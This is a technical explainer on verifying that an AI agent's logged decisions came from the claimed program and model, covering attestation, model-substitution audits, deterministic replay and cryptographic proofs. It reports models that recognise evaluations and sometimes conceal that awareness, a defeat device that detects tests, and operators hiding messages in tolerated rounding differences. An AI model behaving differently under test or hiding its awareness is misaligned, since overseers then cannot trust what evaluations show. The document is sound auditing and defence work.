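Keeping less data also limits later investigations. Soid needs the agent's actual inputs, and an investigator cannot recover them from a hash after the controller deletes the last copy.

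## Whether the examined program is the deployed one

An investigator can use a log of every input to explain a decision only if they also have the program that made it. They need evidence that the program examined in the laboratory is the one that ran on the road, and not a substitute, such as the standard car's program in place of the impatient car's.

### What has to match

An agent program has many parts, and a difference in any of them can change a decision.

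| Part | How the investigator's copy might differ |
|---|---|
| Source code | The archive holds a later version, in which an engineer has already fixed the fault |
| Compiled binary | The company built it from other source code or with another compiler |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | The developer retrained the model after the incident |
| Prompts | The standing instructions have gained or lost a sentence |
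| Tool definitions | A tool has a new description, so the model chooses it in different situations |
| Settings | A limit, a threshold or the degree of randomness has changed |
| Numerical precision | The deployed machine stored each weight in 8 bits, but the copy uses 16 |

The controller can hash the files behind most of these parts and publish a commitment to them before deployment. The commitment can later show that the files the controller reveals are the ones it committed to, but not that the car was running them. File hashes also don't cover the processor, and two processors can round the same calculation differently.

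### From source code to a released program

Soid analyses source code, but a car runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Comparing hashes is often not enough to confirm that a binary came from particular source code, because an ordinary build may write the date, folder names and other such details into the binary. Two builds of the same source can then have different hashes even if nobody tampered with either.

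Developers can make a build reproducible by fixing the compiler version and standardising incidental details. Everyone who compiles the source then gets the same binary, bit for bit. An investigator can compile the source code that the controller supplies and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the deployed binary.

If a binary rebuilt from the source matches the deployed one, the source is the right one, provided that the compiler has not been tampered with. Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a compiler could insert code that appears nowhere in the source. Everyone who used that compiler would get the same tampered binary, so the binaries would still match. A careful investigator would therefore first rebuild the compiler with an unrelated one.

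An investigator usually can't check model weights by rebuilding them, because training rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice, so the investigator has to hash the weights instead. The hash identifies the model but gives no information about what the model learned.

The comparison also needs a reference value from before the dispute. If the controller supplies the deployed binary's hash after the crash, it can supply the hash of the standard program instead. A software transparency log prevents this by publishing the hashes of released software in a tamper-evident list. Devices reject software without proof that the log includes it, and outsiders watch for unexpected entries. A manufacturer could still release a harmful program, but it could not secretly install a special version in one car. The log does not show which release a particular car was running on the day of the crash.

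### How a machine reports its own software

Attestation can supply that missing link, because the hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded:

1. **Measure.** When the machine starts, code fixed in the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on. A protected register combines each new hash with its previous value, as a hash chain does. Software can add to the register but cannot set it back without restarting the machine.
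2. **Sign.** The checker sends a random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer. The chip signs the number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves it. A certificate from the chip's maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. **Compare.** The checker verifies the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the register's value with the one that the published software should produce.

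The toy hash function from the four-entry log shows why substituting a component changes the result. Suppose the start-up software has code 12, the decision program 30 and the model weights 55. The register goes from 0 to 12, then 13, then 45. If someone loads weights with code 56, the register ends at 46 and the comparison fails.

Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a user's Apple device. As Apple described the system in 2024, the company lists the measurements of every production release in a public transparency log and publishes the binaries for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the device checks that a server's attested software appears in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

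This design protects the user's privacy but would only partly help an accident investigator. The servers delete a user's data after answering, so an investigator could learn which software was eligible to handle a request but would not have the inputs to run through it. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers, so in a dispute with Apple, the hardware used to verify the program would come from the company responsible for the program.

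An attestation made when the investigator arrives describes the software the car is running that day, which may include an update installed after the crash. The controller could instead send attestations to an outsider at regular intervals. The chip could also release the key that signs log entries only to software with the right measurement, so that each signature would identify the software that signed the entry.

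The checker still has to trust the chip's design and whoever issues its certificates. The measured software must also have no flaws that would let an intruder change its behaviour after loading. Prompts or tool definitions that an agent downloads later are not measured unless the program measures them. A dishonest controller might run the approved program on one computer while a different one drives the car, unless the attestation covers the connection to the steering and brakes. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on attestation hardware, which are a particular concern when the controller physically holds the machine.

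### When another company runs the model

Many language-model agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers. The harness can log the name of the model it requested, but it may have no evidence of which model produced the response.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution by comparing the probability that the advertised model gives response y to prompt x, P_spec(y|x), with the probability that the service does, P_actual(y|x). The provider is honest if the two distributions match, and has substituted another model if they differ for some of the prompts users send. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. A provider may also substitute a model by accident.

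An auditor can rarely identify a model from one response, since many models could have written it. The auditor can instead send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of responses plausibly come from the same distribution. But honest providers run the same model with different software and settings, so a difference does not prove that the provider substituted another model. A provider might also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which would make the substitution harder to detect.

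*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed for both difficulties that needs only the text of the responses. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and a high temperature can make even the claimed model's own text look unusual. The test therefore looks for responses that remain unusual for that model across temperatures.

The study used 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and from seven services running six substitute models. The honest services ran one of two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every honest service. When a tenth of the responses came from a substitute, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of the 16 settings. Other tests, adjusted to accept the same range of honest settings, had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

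These results are useful for deciding which providers to examine more closely, but an alarm would be weak evidence in court. If one provider in ten were substituting and the test performed exactly at those limits, only about half of its alarms would be correct.

Detection of substitutions was less reliable in the other three settings, and a substitute whose responses resemble those of an accepted configuration would pass by design. The auditor also has to calculate how likely each response is under the claimed model, which outsiders generally cannot do if the model's weights are secret.

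*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses commercial services where outsiders see only a fixed interface and must check responses afterwards. It uses the reasoning summaries that some services display, and notes that methods based only on output or style often have limited robustness against realistic substitution of one model for another.

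An investigator can't determine from a statistical result about a service which model produced the reply that led to the harm. Even if an audit proved that the provider used a different model for a tenth of its responses, that reply might have come from the advertised model. Numerical fingerprints of a model's run, or proofs tied to committed weights, could provide evidence about a single reply.

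### One program with two behaviours

A provider that recognised an auditor's prompts could send only those to the advertised model. A single program can also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's did. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of circumventing emissions tests with software that let its diesel cars emit, in some cases, up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

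In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) reconstructed how the software recognised a test. The software ran in the engine control unit, the computer that manages fuel injection and emissions. Regulators test a car on rollers while it follows a public schedule of speeds, so a manufacturer can calculate how far the car should have travelled at any moment. The American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres.

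The software assumed that a test was under way until it could rule one out:

- **At the start**, it checked air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within set limits, it switched to test mode. Ordinary journeys easily met these conditions too.
- **During the drive**, it compared the distance travelled with pairs of curves, each marking the least and greatest distance expected at that moment in a test. Once the car strayed outside a pair, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the drive. One version from 2009 had seven pairs, and the car left test mode after straying outside all of them. Running the engine for long enough could also end test mode.
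- **In some versions from December 2014**, three of ten profiles included a steering check. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second ruled them out, since a car on rollers has no reason to turn.

The software stored the result in a variable called the "acoustic condition". Other parts of the program used this variable to choose between two sets of engine control values. With one set, the engine could recirculate more exhaust gas, which reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot and puts more load on the filter that traps it.

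Bosch supplied the control unit and its code, and carmakers configured the code by setting constants, including the points on the curves. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. A carmaker could disable a profile by choosing constants that no real drive could match. An investigator with the right code but the wrong constants could therefore be wrong about whether the device was active.

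A car used the same code and constants in the laboratory and on the road, so its hash would have matched in both places, and attestation would have correctly confirmed that it was running the approved software. Program identity held, but a finding based only on the laboratory test would not have met the requirement of deployment relevance.

Analysis of the code did reveal the device. Contag and colleagues built a tool, CurveDiff, to search for it in firmware, the binary software installed in a control unit. The tool looks for two curves that the program reads at the same point in time and compares with the same distance, then checks whether a known emissions test would stay between them.

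The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware images and completed the analysis of 924, averaging less than two minutes per image. CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 images spanning eight years, and 333 of those had at least one active profile. Further automated analysis confirmed that the acoustic condition affected the choice of exhaust recirculation values in 247 images. This count is a minimum because the other images may include devices that affect different parts of the engine.

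The researchers also had to consider whether they had the right programs. The firmware images dated 2012 to 2016 came from Volkswagen's official repair portal. Older images and Bosch's technical documents came from car-tuning websites. The researchers could not be certain that these were authentic, but they checked that important parts of the documents matched the code.

CurveDiff cannot find every device that distinguishes a test from ordinary driving. Contag and colleagues examined firmware and documents for the Fiat 500X and identified what they considered a timer-based defeat device. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the software reduced how often it cleaned the catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides. The researchers noted that this running time matched the length of standard tests.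 CurveDiff's search would miss the device because it used no distance curves.

### When a counterfactual query would find the switch

If soid could analyse the engine software, its success would depend on which values the investigator allowed to vary. Suppose a log comes from a road journey, after the software has ruled out a test and entered road mode. The investigator varies only the engine speed and asks whether the car might have recirculated more exhaust gas. Every path in that query runs in road mode, so the investigator would learn nothing about test mode.

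Varying the distance would not help either, because the software has already stored its decision to rule out each test, and soid leaves everything before the critical moment unchanged. The investigator would also have to let the stored acoustic condition vary. Symbolic execution would then follow both sides of the switch, and the solver could return a case in which only the acoustic condition differs and the car recirculates more gas.

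The switch is easier to find from a laboratory log, because the car is still in test mode. If the investigator lets the distance vary, the solver can choose a distance outside every pair of curves. The software then rules out all the tests and changes the engine's behaviour. Varying only the steering angle could miss the switch, because the software waits a second and the analysis might cover a shorter period. The query must also cover something the switch affects, such as exhaust recirculation.

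An investigator could let every input vary instead of guessing which ones to vary, but the analysis might then take too long. Allowing a single range of positions sharply slowed the crossroads query, and engine software with several pairs of curves could have many more paths. A search like CurveDiff's could first identify the variables worth querying.

The investigator would also need to check that any situation the solver returns can occur. If the solver can choose a stored value freely, it may combine that value with a distance or time that no real drive could produce. The result would prove that the code contains the switch, but not that drivers encounter it.

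### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in tests even if its code contains no readable condition that causes this. Any such tendency lies in the weights, which can't be read the way code can, so researchers usually have to study the model's behaviour or internal activity.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release and described its recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether the thought changed its behavior. Because it comes from a single test, it also cannot show how often the model considers this in ordinary use.

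OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable real tasks from the coding agent Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real tasks.

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, the models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their interpretation of the test may explain part of the gap. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better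 test scores still tended to do better in use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

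A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so in the logged text. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. If a model never mentions a test, an investigator therefore cannot assume that it believed the situation was real.

The same problem affects attempts to reconstruct an incident. OpenAI reports that even when a simulation starts from a real conversation, inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal to the model that the setting is artificial. An investigator could use the same weights, prompts and settings as in the original incident and still see the model behave differently.

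## Checking a logged run by running it again

A replay avoids this problem because it gives the program the inputs recorded during the incident instead of simulated ones. It tests execution correctness if the program is deterministic and the record includes everything that affected it.

### Replaying a whole computer

In 2010, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, presented a way to replay everything that runs on a computer. PeerReview, whose log they adapted, has to be built into each program, but their method works on unmodified software, even without its source code. The software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and a monitor program underneath sees everything that enters or leaves it. An audit has three steps:

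1. **Record.** The monitor logs every input that a second run could not reproduce by itself, such as network messages, keystrokes and clock readings. If an input arrives unprompted, the monitor also logs the exact point in the program at which it arrived, because a clock time would be too imprecise. It doesn't log what the software reads from its disk, since the auditor has a copy of the original disk.
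2. **Sign.** As in PeerReview, the log is a hash chain, and the people who receive the machine's messages keep signed hashes of it.
3. **Replay.** The auditor checks the log against the signed hashes, starts a reference copy of the machine and feeds it the logged inputs at the recorded points. If the copy does anything that differs from the log, the audit reports a fault.

The auditor can give the log and the signed hashes to a court, which can repeat the replay and get the same result. Nobody has to trust the machine's owner or the monitor. If the owner alters the software so that it sends messages the reference copy could never send, no set of recorded inputs will make the replay match those messages.

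### Catching cheats in a game

Haeberlen and colleagues tested the method on Counterstrike, a multiplayer shooting game whose players trade cheating software online. They examined 26 cheats and found that each had to be installed inside the virtual machine, so a replay on a clean copy would diverge. When they ran four of the cheats, the audits failed for the cheater every time and passed for the honest players. They did not run the other 22, so their claim that audits would detect those is based only on how the cheats work.

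At least four of the 26 cheats would be detectable however someone built them. One type gives a player unlimited ammunition. If the player fires more shots than the game allows, no correct run of the game could have produced the resulting messages.

The other 22 are detectable only in their current form. For example, an aimbot points the player's weapon at opponents automatically. A determined cheater could run one on a separate device that sends false mouse movements to the computer. The monitor would log them as ordinary inputs, and the replay would match. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest countering this with keyboards and mice that sign what they send. Like PeerReview's audits, replay misses faults in the reference software.

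Recording and signing reduced the game's frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames a second, mostly because of the recording. Network round-trip time rose from about 0.2 milliseconds to 5 milliseconds. The compressed log grew by 148 megabytes an hour. Replaying a game took about as long as playing it, with 1,987 seconds of play replayed in 1,977 seconds.

When the researchers turned on the game's frame-rate limit, the log grew 18 times as fast. The game filled the time between frames by reading the clock over and over, and the monitor had to record each reading as an input. Slightly delaying repeated readings solved the problem. The prototype gave each virtual machine only one processor core, because recording several cores for replay adds much more overhead.

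Replay suits games because many of the important inputs are signed messages from other players. A self-driving car gets most of its inputs from its own cameras and sensors, so its controller could log false images that replay would not detect, as in the three-car example.

### Why a language model may not repeat itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Sampling software then picks a token, usually with some randomness. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so an investigator who has the seed can reproduce them. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

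Even then, the scores themselves can change from run to run. Computers store most model values as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The order of the operations can therefore change the result, as in this example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025):

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

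In the first line, 0.1 is too small to affect the stored digits of 10²⁰, so rounding discards it. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

A language model computes many long sums, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it divide this work among their cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the processor has only that sum to compute, it may use two cores and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four such sums, it can give each core whole sums and calculate a + b + c + d from left to right. The two results may differ in their last digits.

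Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The reply to one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines, an AI company, identified this as the main reason that language-model services can answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero. The usual calculations for generating text don't depend on which GPU core finishes first, although the cores' unpredictable finishing order had been a common explanation for the variation.

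The company's researchers asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the sums the same in every run, all 1,000 replies were identical.

A difference in one token can change everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier output. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared 512-token replies that a model generated alone with replies to the same prompts on a server handling several requests. The replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first difference. In an agent, the first different token could change which tool the agent calls.

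The type of chip matters too. In tests for *EigenAI* (2026), a system for repeatable inference, outputs were identical on different computers with the same type of GPU, but none matched exactly between two generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and H100. These small differences don't always change the text. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three hardware and software set-ups produced different scores for the same question, but only one predicted a different token.

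### Making the run repeatable

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which prevents it from choosing the fastest method for each batch. A job of 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after an improvement. Gond and colleagues found that one request for a repeatable answer can slow down every other request in its batch. A server produced 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests in a batch, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower method.

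Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. *CoRun* describes an approach that processes each prompt separately and then fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the GPU always divides the work the same way. This approach produced between 15% and 324% more output than methods that fix the order of the sums.

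Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the repeatable modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, produce repeatable results. They ran four configurations while varying the batch and other details of how the server processed the text. Three of the four gave identical scores every time with a Llama model, but all four sometimes gave different scores with a Gemma model. An investigator therefore can't assume that a run is repeatable just because the operator turned on a repeatable mode.

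Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Computer-checked proofs cover its scheduling and main calculations, but they assume that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. Vosti is slower than the other two programs in their default modes. Its guarantee applies to one fixed model, configuration and type of hardware. It covers only repeatability, which Qin and colleagues point out a program could also achieve by giving every token a score of zero.

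Integers avoid the rounding problem because a computer can add them in any order and get the same total, if the total fits in the available space. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical output on different kinds of processor, including CPUs and GPUs, and claims no gain in speed. With this method, an investigator would not need to find the same chip, but the operator would have to run the integer version from the start.

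An operator could also leave the software unchanged and record the conditions of each run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that an auditor with the right information can recompute a model's output exactly, without the slower repeatable modes. The method works only if no calculation depends on which core finishes first. The auditor doesn't need the same hardware, since software can imitate the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs. The rounding errors are evidence of which hardware and software the operator used.

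This applies the idea behind accountable virtual machines to language models, with the batch size as one more input to record. Most of the other inputs are easier to record. For instance, an investigator replaying an agent's run can supply the logged result of each tool call instead of calling the tool again. But a log with only the prompt and the reply would not allow an exact replay, and the company that runs the model may be the only one that knows what else was in the batch.

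### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

If the checker can't reproduce a run exactly, it can compare the numbers from the two runs and allow for small rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider (whoever runs the model) save a small fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model generates text.

The provider computes the fingerprint from the values in the model's last layer before it scores the possible tokens. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values, which are more stable than small ones because rounding can greatly change a small value or even turn it into zero. Storing each value with its position would take 768 bytes, so the provider instead calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 position-value pairs. It saves the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and a two-byte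 number for decoding the positions, for a total of 258 bytes.

The checker needs the model, the prompt and the reply. Because the reply is already complete, the checker can process all its tokens in parallel instead of generating them one by one. It then finds the 128 largest values in its own run and compares them with the values the polynomial gives for the same positions.

The check compares the mantissas and exponents of floating-point numbers separately. In 3.45 × 10³, the mantissa is 3.45 and the exponent is 3. The check fails if too many exponents disagree or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. For models that use 16-bit numbers, the limit on the average mantissa difference is 10 units. When Ong and colleagues ran the same model on different GPUs, the largest average difference was 6.3.

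The check made no errors in Ong and colleagues' tests. It accepted every honest run across three GPU set-ups and three ways of computing attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. It rejected every run in which the provider used another model or secretly added an instruction, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement. It also rejected every run that used 16-bit numbers when the provider had promised 32-bit ones. Those runs were easy to detect because the smallest average mantissa difference was about 27,900 and the limit was 256. The margin was small when the provider used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and they say a reliable test might require matching hardware and software.

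A correct fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could write anything it liked, run the text through the right model and save a genuine fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a cheap model writes the reply and the advertised one only computes the fingerprint. A controller could falsify a log entry the same way, but only before an outsider received the original fingerprint.

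### Checkers that might not check

Like a witness in PeerReview, a checker may skip the work. Since most runs are honest, it could approve everything and usually be right. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a network where strangers run models for one another.

A public random procedure assigns several checkers to each job. Each checker recomputes the model's internal values and publishes a commitment to them. After the checkers have published their commitments, the system chooses a few positions at random and requires them to reveal their values there. A checker that skipped the work won't have the right values, and it loses a deposit if its values differ too much from the provider's. A provider whose work the checkers wrongly reject can ask a new group to repeat the check. The design assumes that most checkers in the network are honest, although a particular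 group may not have an honest majority.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a check costs about 1% as much as the original run, and Ong and colleagues say that theirs can be up to 100 times as fast. Both methods save by processing the finished text in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues say that parallel processing is usually only three to five times as fast, so an auditor shouldn't budget for a hundredfold saving.

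### Using the seed as evidence

Token-DiFR, the main method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks how the provider chose each token, which a fingerprint of internal values cannot do. It requires the provider to use a known seed. Many sampling programs add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

The seed fixes the random numbers, so only differences in the scores can change the choice. The checker calculates its own totals and measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the checker's totals are 2.15 for "go" and 2.10 for "stop", but the provider reported "stop". The gap is only 0.05, which rounding could explain. If the total for "stop" were −3, rounding probably wouldn't explain the gap.

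With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between an honest run and one that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took more tokens, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when the provider had stored the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token most of the time, and those tokens provide no evidence against it.

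The seed also makes cheating harder than it is under purely statistical tests. One such test measures how unlikely the reply is, on average, under the claimed model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the altered model's temperature until the average matched what the claimed model would produce, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

They also developed Activation-DiFR, a fingerprint of the model's internal values. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and generally needed less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Both of their methods require the model's weights.

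### Where to set the threshold

Every check that tolerates rounding needs a limit on how much difference to accept. With a stricter limit, an auditor detects more substitutions but also falsely accuses more honest providers. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about 100 false accusations for every 10,000 honest batches. An auditor could retest each flagged batch, but if the provider's hardware caused the difference, the second test would probably fail too.

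The right limit depends on which runs count as honest. In tests of one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found that their standard score could detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the hardware matched. When they included two types of GPU among the honest runs, the normal range became too wide for the score to detect that change. A third set-up, which used different serving software, differed from the others about as much as a run with compressed working memory did. The researchers left it out of the main honest group, although its operator would have been running the correct model. They say users must decide whether to accept such differences.

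Both customers and operators can exploit the limit on tolerated differences. Ong and colleagues warn that a customer might search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors, so that an honest provider fails the check. Cankaya warns that a dishonest operator can use the tolerated differences to hide messages in a model's output or run undeclared work, so he argues for exact recomputation.

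Some methods try to set the limit more precisely. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares each run with an idealised one at full precision, because rounding should produce errors of a predictable size and a substituted model should produce much larger ones. *TAO* (2025) measures how much each operation inside a model normally varies between types of hardware and sets a separate limit for each operation. If a checker disputes a result, *TAO* repeatedly divides the computation until it finds one operation on which the two sides disagree, so a court would have to rule on a single calculation instead of billions.

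### Spot checks

A provider that answers millions of requests can't have all of them rechecked cheaply, but an auditor can choose some at random. Suppose a fraction f of the runs is false. One random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false run is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of runs that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
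|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of runs that are false and hardly at all on the total number of runs. If a provider uses a cheaper model for one request in a hundred, 300 checks will probably expose it, whether it answers a hundred thousand requests a day or a hundred million. A provider that stands to lose its deposit or its customers if caught has good reason not to cheat.

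The formula assumes that a check detects every false run. If checks detect only a share p of false runs, the formula should use f × p instead of f. Checks can also flag honest runs as false. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 300 checks on a provider that cheats on one run in a hundred would produce about three correct accusations and three false ones.

The provider must also be unable to tell which runs the auditor will check. Karvonen and colleagues note that an outsider can test a public model today by sending requests at temperature zero, which need no seed. That would reveal an accidental fault, but a dishonest provider could pass the test by using the advertised model only for requests at temperature zero.

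Haeberlen and colleagues recommend spot checks where faults are likely to recur and a single fault does little harm. A fatal crash or a large fraudulent payment meets neither condition. If a controller falsified one run in a million, 1,000 random checks would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. If all 1,000 runs passed, that would be good evidence that fewer than about 0.3% of runs were false, but the disputed run could still be false. The controller also has more reason to falsify that run than any other.

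An investigator who knows which run is in dispute can recheck it directly, but a single reply may not contain enough evidence. Token-DiFR often needs hundreds or thousands of tokens, but an agent can order a payment in a few dozen. A fingerprint of the model's internal values can work with that few, but only if the company running the model saved one during the run and gave it to an outsider before anyone knew the payment would matter.

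## Cryptographic proofs that an output came from a given program

Verifiable computation can test a single short run, even if nobody saved a fingerprint at the time. The company that ran the program proves that the logged output follows from that program and the logged inputs. In some systems, an investigator can check the proof without seeing the program.

### What a proof has to guarantee

The prover makes the proof and the verifier checks it. After a crash, the prover would be the controller or a company that runs a model for it, and the verifier would be the investigator. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, list three properties for a prover that runs a model with secret weights w on an input x and reports the result y:

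- **Completeness:** if the prover computed y correctly and followed the procedure, the verifier always accepts.
- **Soundness:** if y is not what the model produces from x, the verifier has only a negligible chance of accepting it.
- **Zero knowledge:** the proof reveals nothing about w.

Completeness in this sense is unrelated to whether a log has an entry for every event. Soundness protects the investigator from a dishonest controller, and zero knowledge keeps the controller's trade secrets private.

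### Checking a product without multiplying

Some calculations can be checked without repeating them. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds gave a simple example, a method for checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Most of a language model's computation consists of such products.

Take A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where the semicolon separates the rows. Their product is [19 22; 43 50], but the prover reports C = [19 22; 43 51]. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times r. If r = (1, 1):

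- Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
- A(Br) = (11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)
- Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The last two lines differ, so C is wrong. The column (0, 1) would also expose the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) would miss it because they multiply the wrong entry by zero. A random column exposes any wrong product at least half the time, so the chance that 20 independent columns all miss it is less than one in a million.

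For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the eight needed to compute the product. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each check takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the usual method.

The prover has to report C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any errors in the second column. In modern proof systems, the prover likewise commits to its values before it receives a random challenge. If no verifier is present, the prover can compute the challenge by hashing its commitments, which gives it no practical way to choose a convenient challenge. The controller can then store the proof with the log, and a court can check it years later.

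Freivalds' check works only for matrix products, and the verifier has to see both matrices, one of which may hold the model's secret weights. A general method has to handle other kinds of programs and keep some of their contents hidden from the verifier.

### From a program to an equation

Judson and colleagues cite one such method for verifiable computation, *Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013). It translates a program written in a restricted form of C into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications.

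A circuit cannot jump from one instruction to another, so the translation repeats the contents of each loop the required number of times and turns each "if" into arithmetic. For instance, suppose a car moves only if the other car signals right, and the code for RIGHT is 2. Let X = signal − 2. The circuit contains two equations:

X × M = Y

(1 − Y) × X = 0

The prover may choose M freely. If the signal is RIGHT, X is 0 and the first equation makes Y equal 0. For any other signal, the second equation makes Y equal 1, and the prover can satisfy the first by setting M to 1/X. The decision, move = 1 − Y, therefore depends on the signal and not on the prover's choice of M.

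The next step combines all the multiplications into one equation. Suppose a program computes (a + b) × c × d, with a = 2, b = 3, c = 4 and d = 2. It performs two multiplications:

| Multiplication | x | Left number | Right number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c × d | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| (a + b) × the first result | 2 | 5 | 8 | 40 |

For each of the last three columns, the prover finds the straight line that passes through both values:

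left(x) = x + 3

right(x) = 6x − 4

result(x) = 32x − 24

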